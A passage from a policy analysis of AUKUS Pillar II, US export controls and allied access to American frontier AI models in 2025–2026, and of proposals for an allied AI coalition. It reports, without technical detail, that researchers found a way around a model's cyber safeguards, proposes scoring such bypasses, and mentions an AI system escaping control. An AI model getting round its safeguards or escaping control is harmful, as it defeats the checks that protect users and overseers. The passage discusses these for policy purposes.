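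Pillar II has also been criticised over money. At the end of the Biden administration, Corben's colleagues at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney found in *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* that, apart from the recent company competitions, none of the three defence departments had set aside funds specifically for near-term Pillar II work. Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, said the three countries were putting "real money" into the signature project, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). Australia will pay its share from its ordinary defence investment budget. Nockels defends this, arguing that innovation programmes often fail when no part of the armed forces is waiting to buy the result. The drawback is that Pillar II has to compete with every other military project for money.

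ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (December 2026), a brief by ASPI fellow Bryce Barros, covers how to turn experiments into equipment. Barros recommends starting from a military problem that the three members share and checking whether existing equipment or better coordination could solve it. Only the remaining gaps would need new technology. He would judge Pillar II by how well the equipment meets agreed requirements and how long it takes to reach its users, rather than by the number of demonstrations. By that standard, most of Nockels's list would not yet count. Charles Edel of the Washington institute CSIS reached a similar view of AUKUS as a whole in *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026), where he compared it to scaffolding that has not yet been shown to bear weight.

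Shephard Media's *Five years on* reports that the three governments have not said what will follow the signature project. Because the candidates have been offered a part only in specific projects, this leaves them little to apply for.

### Expand now or deliver first?

Seok wants the members to invite all four candidates at once, each in the fields where it can contribute, and warns against confirming one while the others wait. His main concern is the effect on American alliances. He argues that a country left out would look like a second-rank ally, and that China would put pressure on whichever one seemed weakest. Opponents of close ties with Washington would also gain support in the excluded country, making it harder to pass the security laws that Pillar II requires.

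The members have done roughly that by moving ahead with Japan. It is hard to tell whether the consequences he predicted have followed, because political uncertainty in Wellington and the quarrel between Ottawa and Washington have causes largely unrelated to Pillar II. Japan has meanwhile tightened its security laws without a promise of membership, but it was the favoured candidate, so its example is weak evidence of how a rejected candidate would behave.

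Wu argues that expansion should produce new technology sooner by bringing in more researchers, more varied knowledge and more money. The institute where he works ranks China first in high-impact research in 57 of 64 critical fields. He dismisses the worry that new partners would dilute the group's focus, because Japan is already committed to deterring China. Even with shared aims, however, a fourth partner would bring a fourth set of export rules, security clearances and budgets.

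The Sydney researchers thought the invitations premature because the three members were still struggling with classification rules and had no clear plan for investment, which left them in no position to organise work with seven countries. Later events partly support this view. In mid-2026 Nockels still named cybersecurity accreditation as one of the more pressing barriers between the original three, and officials hoped to agree practical fixes by the end of the year.

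Waiting for complete success would also be a mistake, because the members could always find another problem to solve before letting anyone in. A sensible compromise would be to bring in partners at the second stage of the signature project. The members could invite Japan to help develop a particular payload or communication system, because it has already worked with them on underwater communication and has technology to offer. South Korea or Canada could join on the same terms if it had a component that the others lacked. To be fair to the candidates, the members would need to publish each project's security requirements, so that a government knows what it must change before it asks parliament for new laws.

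### Candidates find other clubs

Allies with advanced industries have alternatives to waiting for AUKUS. On 21 July 2026 Canada became the first observer of the Global Combat Air Programme, in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter for 2035. Dominguez (2026), in *Canada becomes first observer to British-Italian-Japanese GCAP fighter project*, reports that Canada will receive "enhanced insight" into the programme's management, division of industrial work and security requirements, but will have no part in decisions. The arrangement is meant to help Canada decide whether to seek a larger role.

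This is a clearer offer than the AUKUS members have publicly made to Canada on Pillar II. Canada can study the security requirements and likely costs before committing, and the founders can judge how Canada handles sensitive material before giving it any influence. But the programme centres on a single aircraft and its supporting systems, so it cannot replace cooperation on cyber defence or quantum technology.

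American restrictions helped create this alternative. Japan had spent years discussing a new fighter with the United States. Gregg Rubinstein, a defence specialist writing for the United States Studies Centre, explains that the talks broke down because Washington limited the technology it would transfer and Japan insisted on managing the programme itself. Japan then turned to Britain and Italy. It has since been building defence ties across the Indo-Pacific without Washington's direct involvement, according to The Straits Times' *How Shinjiro Koizumi is redefining Japan’s security strategy as defence minister*.

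A country can belong to more than one of these groups, as Britain does with AUKUS and the fighter programme, but the groups draw on the same engineers and defence budgets. If Canada joins the fighter programme fully, it may have less money for Pillar II by the time its members have a project to offer.

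## Access to American frontier AI models, 2025–2026

Access to the strongest AI models depends on the American companies that make them and, increasingly, on the US government, whereas the three AUKUS governments can decide together what to share in Pillar II. In January 2025 the Biden administration planned to let 18 partners receive advanced chips and model weights almost freely. The Trump administration dropped that plan, and in June 2026 it barred all foreigners, allied or not, from two models made by Anthropic. It lifted the ban after 18 days. Allies have since won a general promise of "timely access" from the Five Eyes interior ministers, and British government testers have regained early access to new models.

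### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule extended licensing requirements for the most advanced AI chips to the whole world and, for the first time, controlled model weights. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the control on weights applied to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models weaker than the best downloadable ones.

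| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners | Almost no limits for companies with headquarters in this tier | No licence needed |
| Middle | Most of the world | Small orders free, larger ones within limits | Licence needed and normally refused |
| Restricted | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | In effect banned | Licence needed and normally refused |

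The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The top tier included all the Five Eyes countries, but also Ireland and Taiwan, which have no defence treaty with the United States.

Many treaty allies were in the middle tier. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish research institute PISM, lists Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and every country that had joined the EU since 2004 in that tier. Of the EU's 27 members, 17 were outside the top tier. CEPA, a Washington institute, thought the administration had overlooked how closely Poland and the Baltic states were aligned with the United States.

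Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Poland could import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips. Its government could double that limit by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. Approved national companies could apply for up to 320,000 chips each over two years. Approved companies from top-tier countries could also build data centres in middle-tier countries, but had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the top tier.

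The Bureau of Industry and Security said it exempted top-tier countries from the controls on model weights because their governments had measures against diversion and their economies encouraged firms to profit from using AI. Hmaidi, an analyst quoted by Euronews (2025), still found the choice of European countries "baffling". She suggested that the excluded countries were left out because they were less advanced in AI, but called that reasoning short-sighted because a country like Portugal might want large data centres within five years.

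The top tier also differed from the bureau's exemption list for chipmaking equipment, published six weeks earlier, which covered nearly all of the EU but not South Korea or Taiwan. For the equipment list, Washington needed governments that could control their own exporters, while for the top tier it was choosing countries that could safely receive chips and model weights.

The tiers also divided the EU's single market. In a joint statement published by the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Goods normally move freely between EU countries, but under the rule a shipment of chips from Germany to Poland would have been an export to a lower tier.

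On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". It promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. The regulations therefore still contained an unenforced control on model weights, with an exemption for 18 partners, when the department adopted a much harsher policy in June 2026.

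### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, particularly against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Anthropic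 switched both models off for everyone that night.

The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argues that the weakness was minor because, in its tests, less capable models could do the same things, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 kept little from a rival. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the letter gave outsiders no evidence to check Anthropic's account against.

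The Commerce Department based its licence requirement on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The other lets it require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing this, but finds no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

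The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked this power. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

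On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued a second letter. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the safer version, so for four days foreigners remained blocked from it even though the government allowed some use of the less restricted Mythos 5.

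The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to give more partners, including foreign ones, access to Mythos 5.

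### Why nationality was hard to check

The account, payment details and internet address available to an online service may suggest where a customer is, but they do not establish citizenship. A Canadian and an American in the same Seattle office may share a company account, and a program running on that account may send requests for both. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic could not build one first, and switching the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply.

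Fortune (2026) reported that the order extended to Anthropic's non-citizen employees, so it could have kept engineers away from the models just as the company needed to repair the safeguards. Companies usually know in advance which projects fall under the rules on "deemed exports" to foreign colleagues, but here the department put two finished products under control in one evening.

The letter of 26 June largely avoided both problems by approving organisations, including their foreign staff. The AUKUS licence exemption also relies on approved organisations, but a model's developer can apply such a rule more easily because it already has a contract with each organisation and can give it separate access. The organisation must then control who uses its account. This method does not require the organisation to be American, so limiting the first approvals to US organisations was a choice about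 whom to trust.

### How the allies responded

The directive did not distinguish the closest allies from rivals, and Britain and Australia received no exemption as members of the Five Eyes. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Australia's government and a few companies had gained access to an earlier version of the model only a week before the order, according to *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way to Combat Increasingly*, a blog post by the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers.

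The European Commission objected within two days. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the security of such models "a shared challenge" and said emergency measures should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews (2026).

The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that representatives of several countries raised a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick on 15 June, at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Évian, France. They argued that better access would help G7 countries defend themselves against hackers from rivals such as China. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement. The next day Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026), which relayed another outlet's report on a partisan American site, described a flat refusal. Two weeks later the administration let foreigners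 use Fable 5 again, but for everyone rather than through a scheme for allies.

The people involved had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. A list of countries would be simpler, but any ally left off it could complain, as the Baltic states did in 2025. Approving companies would let Washington accept a well-protected Polish bank without judging Poland as a whole, but it would take far more work, and each company would depend on an American official's decision. In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cyber-security experts to assess the implications of frontier AI for financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

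On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber-security agencies issued a three-page warning that frontier AI would make attacks faster, cheaper and more damaging. The Daily Aus' *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI* quotes them as saying the threat was "months away, not years". The Guardian's *AI models that can take down governments and business months away* (2026) called the public warning surprising and noted that it followed the order against Anthropic. The Americans signed it too, so it was unlikely to be a protest against the order. At the time, Washington was still barring the other four countries' citizens from one of the best tools for finding weaknesses in their own software.

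The Five Eyes interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs as *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security. They also discussed which model characteristics might require more government scrutiny, but announced no common test.

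The ministers did not say who would get access, how quickly, or whether the United States would limit its power to withdraw that access. Their departments also did not control the most important decision, since the Commerce Department had issued the June directive.

### Vetted defenders and the White House list

Until the summer of 2026, American companies largely chose which outsiders could use their strongest cyber models. Anthropic did so through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak, programmes that give defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. Glasswing's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic says it also has international partners, but it did not name their countries when it announced the end of the June controls.

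In July, the White House began to take over decisions about access to frontier models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, cites two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. OpenAI had already restricted its GPT-5.6 release at the administration's request. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases, but this doesn't rule out informal pressure over who gets early access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, also describes power moving from the companies to the government.

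By September, American companies were eager to join a government "trusted partner" programme that offered access to advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread confusion about the programme. In August, the administration had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Foreign companies probably found the programme even harder to understand than American ones did. The AUKUS exemption, by contrast, had published conditions.

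### Britain's testers lose and regain early access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to new models until American officials had reviewed them. It did so "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A month earlier, the American and British ministers in Sydney had promised to enable timely access.

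Britain got the decision reversed. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach that outcome. When Bloomberg asked whether the change would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

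This is the most concrete concession to an ally since June, but it only lets a government agency test models. It does not give British companies or hospitals the right to use them. Britain also had an unusual amount to offer in return. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates such models, and an ally without a comparable institute would have less to bargain with. The arrangement resembles, in form, the NSA's bilateral dealings with third parties.

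### New chip rules in November

The Commerce Department issued its replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 15 November 2026. The new rule took effect four days later and formally removed the control on model weights and the exemption for the 18 partners, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It limits how much computing power a data centre anywhere in the world may provide to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries.

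The rule also requires licences, with some exceptions, to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore and the Emirates signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration with the United States on the day the department issued these restrictions. Israel also signed, but its chip designers cannot obtain one of the two approved statuses the new rule creates. Joining a supply-chain initiative with the United States evidently did not settle whether the US government would trust a country with advanced chips.

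WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. Because Congress had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act, the doubt lawyers had raised about the June directive also applied to this industry-wide rule.

### Security, dependence and versions of different strength

The American security case rests on what these models can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an intelligence assessment that AI could support offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A hostile intelligence service would need only an account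 to use such a model. It could open one in an allied country, but it could also get access by recruiting an American or using a front company in the United States. The danger is therefore a clearer reason to check all users of the strongest models carefully than to ban people by nationality.

Allies can answer that they need the same tools to protect themselves. Narayan said that two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The United States also benefits from such work, because hackers who break into an ally's defence networks, as they did in Japan, may find American secrets there. Withholding a defensive tool from an ally can therefore increase the risk of leaks, which the restriction is meant to reduce.

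The allies also worry about dependence. On 12 June every customer lost both models within hours, and an ally that had built its cyber-defence around them would have had no time to prepare. Sydney Criminal Lawyers argues that relying on AI platforms under US government control will leave Australia vulnerable. Repeated interruptions might also push customers towards models that Washington cannot switch off, including Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download. These may be weaker, but a company that needs a service every day may accept that in return for more certain access.

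Offering stronger and weaker versions of a model could ease the conflict. Most foreigners would use a version like Fable 5, and only vetted defenders would get one like Mythos 5. Washington could then restrict the most dangerous abilities without interrupting ordinary work. This approach depends on the safeguards that separate the versions, since anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot make any model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

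Anthropic therefore proposes a common scale for judging bypasses. Developers would score each bypass by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. Governments could then reserve shutdowns for serious cases and ask for repairs in minor ones. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. These companies all have a commercial interest in avoiding shutdowns, so governments would need to test the scores independently.

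Even with reliable safeguards, Fable 5 would not give allied defenders all they need. It is designed to block requests that could serve either attack or defence, and searching for a flaw to repair looks much like searching for one to exploit. A German electricity company checking its own systems would therefore want the stronger version, which the US government initially restored only to American organisations. The US government could extend that approval to allied organisations if their own governments vetted them and accepted responsibility for reporting misuse. Publishing the criteria and giving notice before non-emergency withdrawals would address much of the complaint about dependence. The United States could still cut off a careless user without withdrawing access from others in the same country.

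## Proposals for an allied AI coalition, tested against the precedents

In 2026 the US government decided case by case which foreigners could use the strongest American models. Several published proposals would replace those decisions with a standing coalition whose members and rules are known in advance. They mostly assume one membership list, although the earlier coalitions suggest that model weights, chips, the use of models and safety findings each need a separate list.

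### How the proposals have changed since 2024

The early proposals treated the United States and its allies as a natural group. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) argued that they could use their lead in AI to advance global security and prosperity. O'Keefe modeled the proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States, the leading nuclear power, offered to promote peaceful uses of its technology while limiting the dangers. Also in 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an "entente" of democracies.

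By 2026 it was less certain that Washington wanted its allies in an AI coalition. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the White House now judged allies by how much they could help it win the AI race, and no longer considered shared values and security interests enough. Some proposals leave the United States out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford University, calls on "bridge powers", countries between the two AI superpowers, to pool data, research and the expensive first stage of training. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

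AI companies have made proposals too. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Amodei and other executives called for an American-led coalition, according to Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO and Tech Executives Call for US AI Coalition*. The coalition would have supervised access to the most powerful models and excluded China, PYMNTS reports. A month earlier, OpenAI had backed an American-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). President Trump has rejected executives' calls for coordinated regulation, NDTV Profit reports.

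### Three designs

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in 2024, before the disputes over access. He proposes copying the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies belong to one of three tiers. The tiers differ in how much a country pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. For AI, the main computing cluster would be in the United States, under American security. Allies would use the models remotely or, if security were strong enough, keep copies at licensed companies or agencies. Belfield expects Washington to consult allies without giving them a vote, so their main protection would be the threat to leave.

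Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, gives allies more formal power. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It models the project on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation whose members held shares. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders.

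Excluding a willing applicant counts as a major decision, so a large majority would have to agree to keep a candidate out. This reverses Wassenaar's consensus rule, under which any one member can block an applicant. The founders would start with 67% of the shares between them. If the rule means two-thirds of all shares, the United States would at first need almost every other founder's support to exclude anyone, including China. Washington seems very unlikely to accept that.

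Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026 in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The coalition he proposes would start with democracies and gradually admit less closely aligned countries that met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He does not say who would decide whether a country met them. His company competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the restrictions he recommends.

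| Design | Members | What they share | Who decides on entry | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, and some NATO or EU allies such as the Netherlands and France | Costs, and use of the models | The founding states agree on the project, and Washington has the final say afterwards | Advanced chips only if they adopt certified rules for frontier AI |
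| Forethought | The Five Eyes, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, then any country that invests and accepts the rules | Costs, profits, votes and encrypted parts of the weights | Applicants get in unless two-thirds vote to exclude them | Cheap, restricted use of models and a share of profits, if they stop training frontier models |
| Amodei | Democracies first, then others that meet the standards | Chips, chipmaking equipment, safety rules and defence | No named body | A chance to join later, but no chips or equipment for adversaries |

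Belfield includes Taiwan because of its chip factories. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, though Taiwan could join later. Taiwan's status was a problem for Chip 4 too.

### Four assets and two test cases

The Netherlands, which controls the most advanced chipmaking scanners, is outside the Five Eyes, while New Zealand is a full member but has no comparable place in the chip supply chain. A coalition that decided membership separately for each asset would treat the two countries very differently.

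| Asset | Closest precedent | Netherlands | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training methods | AUKUS licence exemption | Outside until its controls are comparable | Outside until its controls are comparable |
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | The 2023 understanding | Indispensable | Useful mainly against re-exports |
| Use of models | Licensed access | Approved organisations | Approved organisations |
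| Safety findings | Intelligence sharing by subject | Inside for general findings | Inside for general findings and some sensitive ones |

A stolen copy of model weights cannot be recalled, so comparable controls should be the first test, as they were for the AUKUS exemption. New Zealand's record in the Five Eyes would help it qualify, but it has no frontier developer and little obvious need to hold the weights. Dutch law alone might not keep the weights in the Netherlands, because controlled goods normally move between EU countries without an export licence. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let both countries receive weights without a licence.

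Training methods also raise the question of who controls what the partners develop together. AUKUS partners accepted American authority over re-exports. By contrast, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023 to create a Five Eyes working group on military AI would make knowledge a country produced in a joint project subject only to that country's export laws, according to DefenseScoop's *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence* (2023). That rule would suit a training method invented in New Zealand, but it would suit a model adapted from American weights much less well, because the adapted model would still contain most of what the Americans wanted to protect.

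To cover chips, the coalition has to include the Netherlands, whether or not the other members trust it with secrets. In Amodei's design, each member keeps full authority over its own affairs, but he also supports the MATCH Act, which could override Dutch export decisions.

Countries that buy chips need another list. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping country tiers after the Diffusion Rule, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland. All three can be safe customers without joining a coalition that blocks scanner exports.

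Remote use of a model resembles China's supervised use of the Cyber 172 computer, but a developer can supervise customers by checking their requests and closing accounts, which is far cheaper than keeping a technician on site. The test for access can therefore apply to the organisation rather than its country, so a Dutch electricity company and a New Zealand one could qualify on the same terms.

New Zealand has a slightly better claim in theory, because the Five Eyes ministers promised "timely access" in August. But Britain's AI Security Institute said in a letter published in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. NATO membership does not help the Netherlands much either. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc,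 2026) describes Washington deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

Governments could share most safety findings widely. In November 2026 the Netherlands, Canada, France, Finland, Norway and Bahrain signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and give early warnings. New Zealand, the United States and China were not among the first signatories. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

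A working technique for defeating a model's safeguards should be shared with fewer countries, at least until the developer has fixed the flaw. Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership in October 2026 and plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, according to the official text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes, but the Netherlands does not. The 2023 bill similarly would have had the Five Eyes working group share its results with other allies where the members agreed, according to U.S. Congress' *H. R. 6425 (Five Eyes countries AI initiative)*.

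### Do the precedents carry over to AI?

The British and American governments owned the codebreaking they agreed to exchange in 1946, but private companies own the strongest AI models. Belfield thinks nationalising these companies would cost trillions of dollars and provoke long legal fights, so he proposes a partnership in which they can still make a profit. Governments have brought private companies into coalitions before, including ASML and the F-35's manufacturer.

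Because private companies own the technology, an ally needs commitments from both the US government and the developers. Britain's testers found this when the White House intervened in their voluntary agreements with developers. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* therefore recommends that Australia seek both. It also recommends making American data-centre construction in Australia conditional on access to computing power for running models.

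Another objection is that allies have much less to offer now than in 1946, when Britain was close to an equal partner in codebreaking. No group of middle powers could match the scale of American investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

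Money does not capture everything an ally can contribute, however. American developers depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, and Belfield also points to British and Canadian researchers and cheap French, Canadian and Scandinavian electricity. He suggests that allies could threaten to build a rival project if Washington excluded them, but concedes that this would be a second-best choice, and a doubtful one for East Asian countries that rely on American defence.

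Contributing also does not guarantee influence. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the resulting atomic bomb after the war. Forethought proposes that the other democracies form a group before they negotiate with Washington, then ask for influence over only a few decisions, such as when to release a model. This seems more realistic than asking for equal votes, provided that they bargain before handing over what Washington needs.

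Weights are easier to steal in full than the secrets of earlier coalitions, because copying them gives a thief the whole model, whereas copying an intelligence report gives a spy only that report. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and giving each founder one part, so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine founders.

Under the invented 2% annual leak rate from the start of this reference, if nine countries each held a full copy of the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If the weights were split so that a thief needed parts from at least six countries, and leaks were independent, the chance would be less than one in 100 million. The real advantage would be much smaller, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an insider at the data centre might then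 copy them all at once. Splitting the weights mainly stops one government from taking the model for itself. The risk of theft depends more on how many places run the model and how well they protect it.

Accession talks may also be too slow. Britain and Australia waited 24 years for their licence exemption, but Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead over China of only 12 to 24 months. Even a short delay can matter in cyber-defence, and Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI*.

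A coalition could avoid negotiating again for every model by approving countries and organisations in advance and letting them receive any model below an agreed level of danger. The Diffusion Rule did something like this by exempting closed models that were weaker than the best downloadable ones, so the limit would have moved as technology improved. A list of approved countries can also be updated quickly, as when Washington revised its table of countries with matching export controls 11 days after publishing it in 2024. Changing a country's laws usually takes longest, but governments could start before they know which model they will want.

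Having several rings of membership could make excluded countries resentful or push them towards a rival group. When Kazakhstan joined China's AI organisation as well as Pax Silica, American officials objected in a letter, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

Allies are also organising without the United States. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. The countries included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports that Canada has joined the EU's supercomputing network and has suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate models.

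These groups are not hostile to the United States, and Canada could belong to all of them while still sharing intelligence with Washington. Having separate groups for separate assets may reduce resentment, since the Netherlands would be central to one and peripheral to another. That benefit disappears if Washington treats every outside membership as disloyalty. Outsiders are also more likely to accept exclusion if they know what would qualify them to join. Forethought would also offer them a share of the profits, but in return they would have to give up training their own frontier models.

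### The case against a closed coalition

Some critics object to the idea of an allied coalition altogether. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei, Ryan (2026) argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whichever side their government is on, and that an AI system that escaped control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need to go where the dangers are, which may be outside the coalition. Countries are also less likely to follow rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that many developing countries have weak cyber-defences and overstretched hospitals, yet they appear in Amodei's plan only as possible recipients of benefits.

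Ryan prefers the example of the nuclear age, which produced alliances but also inspections and a non-proliferation treaty that included rivals. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI, and a body broader than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems. He acknowledges that negotiations on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft, but he takes this as a reason to start early.

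*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a different way to include a rival. The United States and China would lead a group of states working to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, and each could check the other's compliance. They would be the first members of the group's executive council, which would stay small to act quickly. The agreement would put the two most important developers under the same rules, but it would not satisfy Ryan, because the countries most exposed to the dangers would still have little say.

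The critics are most persuasive about safety. CoCom could keep computers from the Soviet Union without Soviet cooperation, but an allied coalition cannot make a Chinese laboratory safe by excluding it. The critics' case is weaker on model weights, because Ryan's argument for broad inspection does not require giving every inspector a copy of the model, just as nuclear powers could join the non-proliferation treaty without publishing their weapon designs.

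The two approaches conflict most over chips. China would have little reason to admit inspectors from countries that refused to sell it advanced chips, unless it gained something by passing inspection. Belfield's separate agreement on chips outlines a possible bargain, in which countries could import advanced chips once an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. For that to work with China, Washington would have to let China qualify, the concession supporters of chip controls most want to avoid.
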